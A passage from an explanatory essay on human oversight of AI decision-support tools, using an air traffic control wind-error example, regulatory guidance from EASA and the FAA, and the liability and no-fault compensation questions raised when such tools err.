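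The November proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. In June, EASA (2026) released a further draft of its technical guidance that extends to Level 3, including operations where the human user is not present. Comments on that draft were due by 12 August.

EASA warns in its paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, and how a provider will detect worsening performance and drift after release. These questions are central to the wind example, but EASA offers them as a starting point for discussion and does not set a standard for a good answer.

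Under one of EASA's proposed principles, an AI tool that aviation organisations use may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. A provider might read this generously and claim that its controllers provide that verification. The experiments described earlier are a strong reason to reject that claim, because people who use an imperfect aid miss some of its errors. A controller who checks the recommendation against the same wind forecast that the tool used also isn't independent of the tool.

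### One agency as operator and overseer

The difficulty is different in the United States, where the same agency runs air traffic control and oversees its safety. The FAA's Air Traffic Organization employs the controllers and operates the centres, and a separate FAA office oversees the safety of their work. When an airline buys new software, the FAA judges another organisation's decision, but the FAA itself chose SMART, uses it, formally accepts its risks and oversees its safety.

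This arrangement has practical advantages because the overseers understand the operation and a single administrator can order both sides to act. But that administrator answers to Congress for delays as well as safety, and overseers who faulted the tool would also be faulting their own agency for choosing it.

The oversight has failed before, as with the relabelled errors at Dallas-Fort Worth and the oversight office's limited access to information.

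Outside bodies provide some oversight of the FAA. The inspector general and the Government Accountability Office can audit it, the NTSB can investigate accidents, and members of Congress can ask questions, as they have about SMART. They mostly act after a decision has been made, and a tool doesn't need their approval before controllers or traffic managers use it.

Separating the regulator from the operator would make it easier for the regulator to refuse a tool, but would not ensure that it did. Switzerland had a separate regulator before the Überlingen collision, but the regulator's doubts about controllers working alone had not ended the practice. A separate regulator needs access to the tool's records, the power to stop its use, and the willingness to use that power when doing so delays flights.

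### Blame without the means to prevent harm

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had little control, while the system and the organisation behind it escape much of the scrutiny. The operator then protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision.

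The controller in the invented case could easily end up in this position, because an investigator can replay her acceptance of the turn in a few minutes but would have to compare dozens of flights to find the wind fault.

Operators can still be at fault under Elish's idea. At Guam, the radar controller's lapse in monitoring and the FAA's suppression of the warning were both failures, and neither excuses the other. Investigators will miss the suppressed warning if they stop at the controller's mistake, and could miss that mistake if they treat every controller as a scapegoat.

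Governments often permit a risky algorithm on the condition that a person oversees it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people are largely unable to provide the protection these policies expect of them. He also argues that the requirement can make matters worse, because it gives officials a reason to adopt a flawed tool and someone on the front line to blame when it fails.

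Gaube and colleagues support human oversight but accept much of this. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it. They also cite Green's point that some oversight may not be humanly possible.

The evidence on operators supports Green in part. Clinicians accepted advice from deliberately biased models even when shown an explanation, but Allegheny County's hotline staff corrected many wrong scores. So human oversight can work, at least for single cases where people have their own information. Green's criticism applies most strongly to repeated errors that look plausible each time, since even the hotline staff didn't find the fault behind the wrong scores.

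### Making oversight more than a formality

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions that an overseer has to meet. The controller in the example meets some of them:

- **Causal power.** She can reject the turn, so she has power over this case. She has none over the software.
- **Access to knowledge.** She can see the predicted distance but not that the software has used the wind from another altitude.
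- **Self-control.** She has to be able to act on her own judgement, which is harder when she is exhausted or handling too many aircraft.
- **Fitting intentions.** She has to want to reduce the risk. A controller who accepts everything because managers praise high acceptance rates does not meet this condition.

These conditions make a vague demand for oversight specific enough for an employer to check. But how much knowledge or power is enough still depends on the tool and the harm it could do.

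For a systematic error, probably nobody in the control room meets the first two conditions. The developer could meet both, but won't look for the fault unless something prompts a search. An organisation can meet the conditions by connecting the developer with the controllers, for example by requiring the developer to answer every report. The managers who decide whether to make that connection are therefore answerable if it is missing, even though they never saw the recommendation.

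Green proposes placing the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the task at all. It would also have to show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and could no longer just cite the presence of a human as its safeguard. The public could then review the agency's case.

An air traffic provider could meet part of this demand by running a simulation that plants 50 wrong recommendations among many sound ones and counting how many the controllers reject. If they rejected 45, the measured catch rate would be 90 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 78 and 97 per cent. The provider would also have to report results for each kind of error, since controllers might catch every turn towards a visible aircraft but miss every error caused by the wind. The measured rate would have the same weaknesses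 as other catch rates from experiments.

Strict tests could also keep out a tool that would help. In the Swedish trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. A hospital that refused the tool until it had proof that radiologists catch the tool's mistakes would have left some of those cancers undetected. An agency should therefore compare the tool and its overseers with existing practice, which also has errors. If the agency can't show that operators catch a certain type of error, it doesn't always have to reject the tool, but it should rely on a safeguard other than the operator, such as an independent source of wind data.

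### The case for leaving the final decision with the operator

Operators often have information that the tool lacks, such as a pilot's report that he cannot climb any further. This is a reason to give them the final decision even if they are poor at finding systematic errors.

Operators can also act in time. A controller who sees two aircraft converging can turn one of them within seconds, while a developer may need weeks to correct the software. Even a perfect system for finding patterns would need a few cases of each new error before it could detect one, and the operator would have to catch those cases.

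Another reason is that when instructions conflict, as the controller's and the collision-avoidance system's did at Überlingen, everybody involved has to know beforehand which one to follow. This argument doesn't always favour a human, because a rule that crews follow the collision-avoidance system would have been just as clear. For most decision support, though, the operator is the natural choice, because she is already talking to the pilots and has to manage the consequences.

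These are good reasons to let the controller decide about each aircraft, but they don't make her answerable for a fault in the software at every centre. An employer can separate the two responsibilities by judging her on whether she used the evidence available to her, and judging management and the developer on whether they looked for patterns and acted on what they found.

Blaming operators for every wrong recommendation they accept would also change how they use the tool. Catching more errors already means rejecting more sound advice, and a traffic manager who expected punishment for each error might reject nearly everything, so the organisation would lose most of the tool's benefits. But an operator who never has to answer for errors has less reason to check for them. Judging operators by what a competent colleague would have done with the same information avoids both problems better than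 a rule that they are always or never responsible.

### Compensation without finding a culprit

A person harmed by a tool's error may need money long before anyone has established who is answerable. Under negligence law, an injured patient normally has to prove that somebody owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused foreseeable harm. Holm and colleagues argue that AI advice makes this much harder to prove.

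In one hypothetical case, a junior doctor works in a busy emergency department, and her employer has told her to use an AI system that outperforms the average specialist. The system estimates a 76 per cent chance of condition A, and she treats the patient for it. But the patient has a rarer condition, for which that treatment is very risky. Many conscientious doctors would have done the same, so a court might find her not negligent. Better tools could therefore reduce injuries while making it harder for each injured patient to get compensation.

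One bad outcome doesn't prove that the tool in this example was defective. Even if its percentages were exactly right, 24 of every 100 such patients would have something other than A. Only comparing its percentages with the actual diagnoses of many patients could show whether it was overconfident.

Under strict product liability, an injured person has to show only that a defective product caused the harm, not that anyone was negligent. Holm and colleagues consider this more promising for systematic errors, because a system that regularly misclassifies an identifiable group of patients is arguably defective. It helps less with scattered errors. If two tools each identified 97 of 100 cancer patients but missed a different three, neither would be defective just because the other caught a patient it missed.

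A product claim faces other obstacles. When Holm and colleagues wrote, some jurisdictions did not treat pure software as a product. The EU's revised product liability directive does, for products sold from December 2026. The patient is also rarely the customer, and some courts consider whether a professional stood between the product and the harm. In the UK, a producer can argue that the state of knowledge at the time did not allow it to discover the defect. The developer in the wind example would struggle with that defence, because rerunning recorded flights by direction would have revealed the fault.

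A no-fault scheme avoids most of these disputes because compensation depends only on whether the outcome of treatment was unexpected and harmful. New Zealand has had such a scheme for personal injuries since 1974. Injured patients there cannot sue for damages but can claim from a fund, whose staff gather the evidence and decide whether the injury was a necessary part or an ordinary consequence of the treatment. Patients also had to show medical error from 1992 until the government dropped that condition in 2005. General taxation and levies on workers pay for treatment injuries.

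The usual objection to no-fault compensation is its cost, because more patients qualify. New Zealand's reforms increased both access to compensation and spending on it. Critics also argue that hospitals and developers will take less care if nobody has to be at fault. Holm and colleagues suggest that developers could contribute to the fund, and that the fund could take over patients' rights and recover money from a developer whose design or manufacture caused the harm.

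That right of recovery would matter a great deal for finding systematic errors. Holm and colleagues see an advantage in claims handlers not having to ask why the AI system malfunctioned. This does help the patient, but a fund that paid every claim without recording the cause could pay for the same error for years. Suppose a fault harms 30 patients at 25 hospitals. Most of the hospitals see one odd case, while the fund receives all 30 claims. If its staff record which tool and version the doctor used, they could notice the pattern before any of the hospitals do, and the prospect of recovering the money would give them a reason to look.

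Holm and colleagues wrote about medicine, and a compensation fund would be less useful in air traffic control. Most wrong recommendations there lead to a delay or a near miss, with no injured person to make a claim, so very few would be reported to the fund. Compensation also would not protect the controller from discipline.
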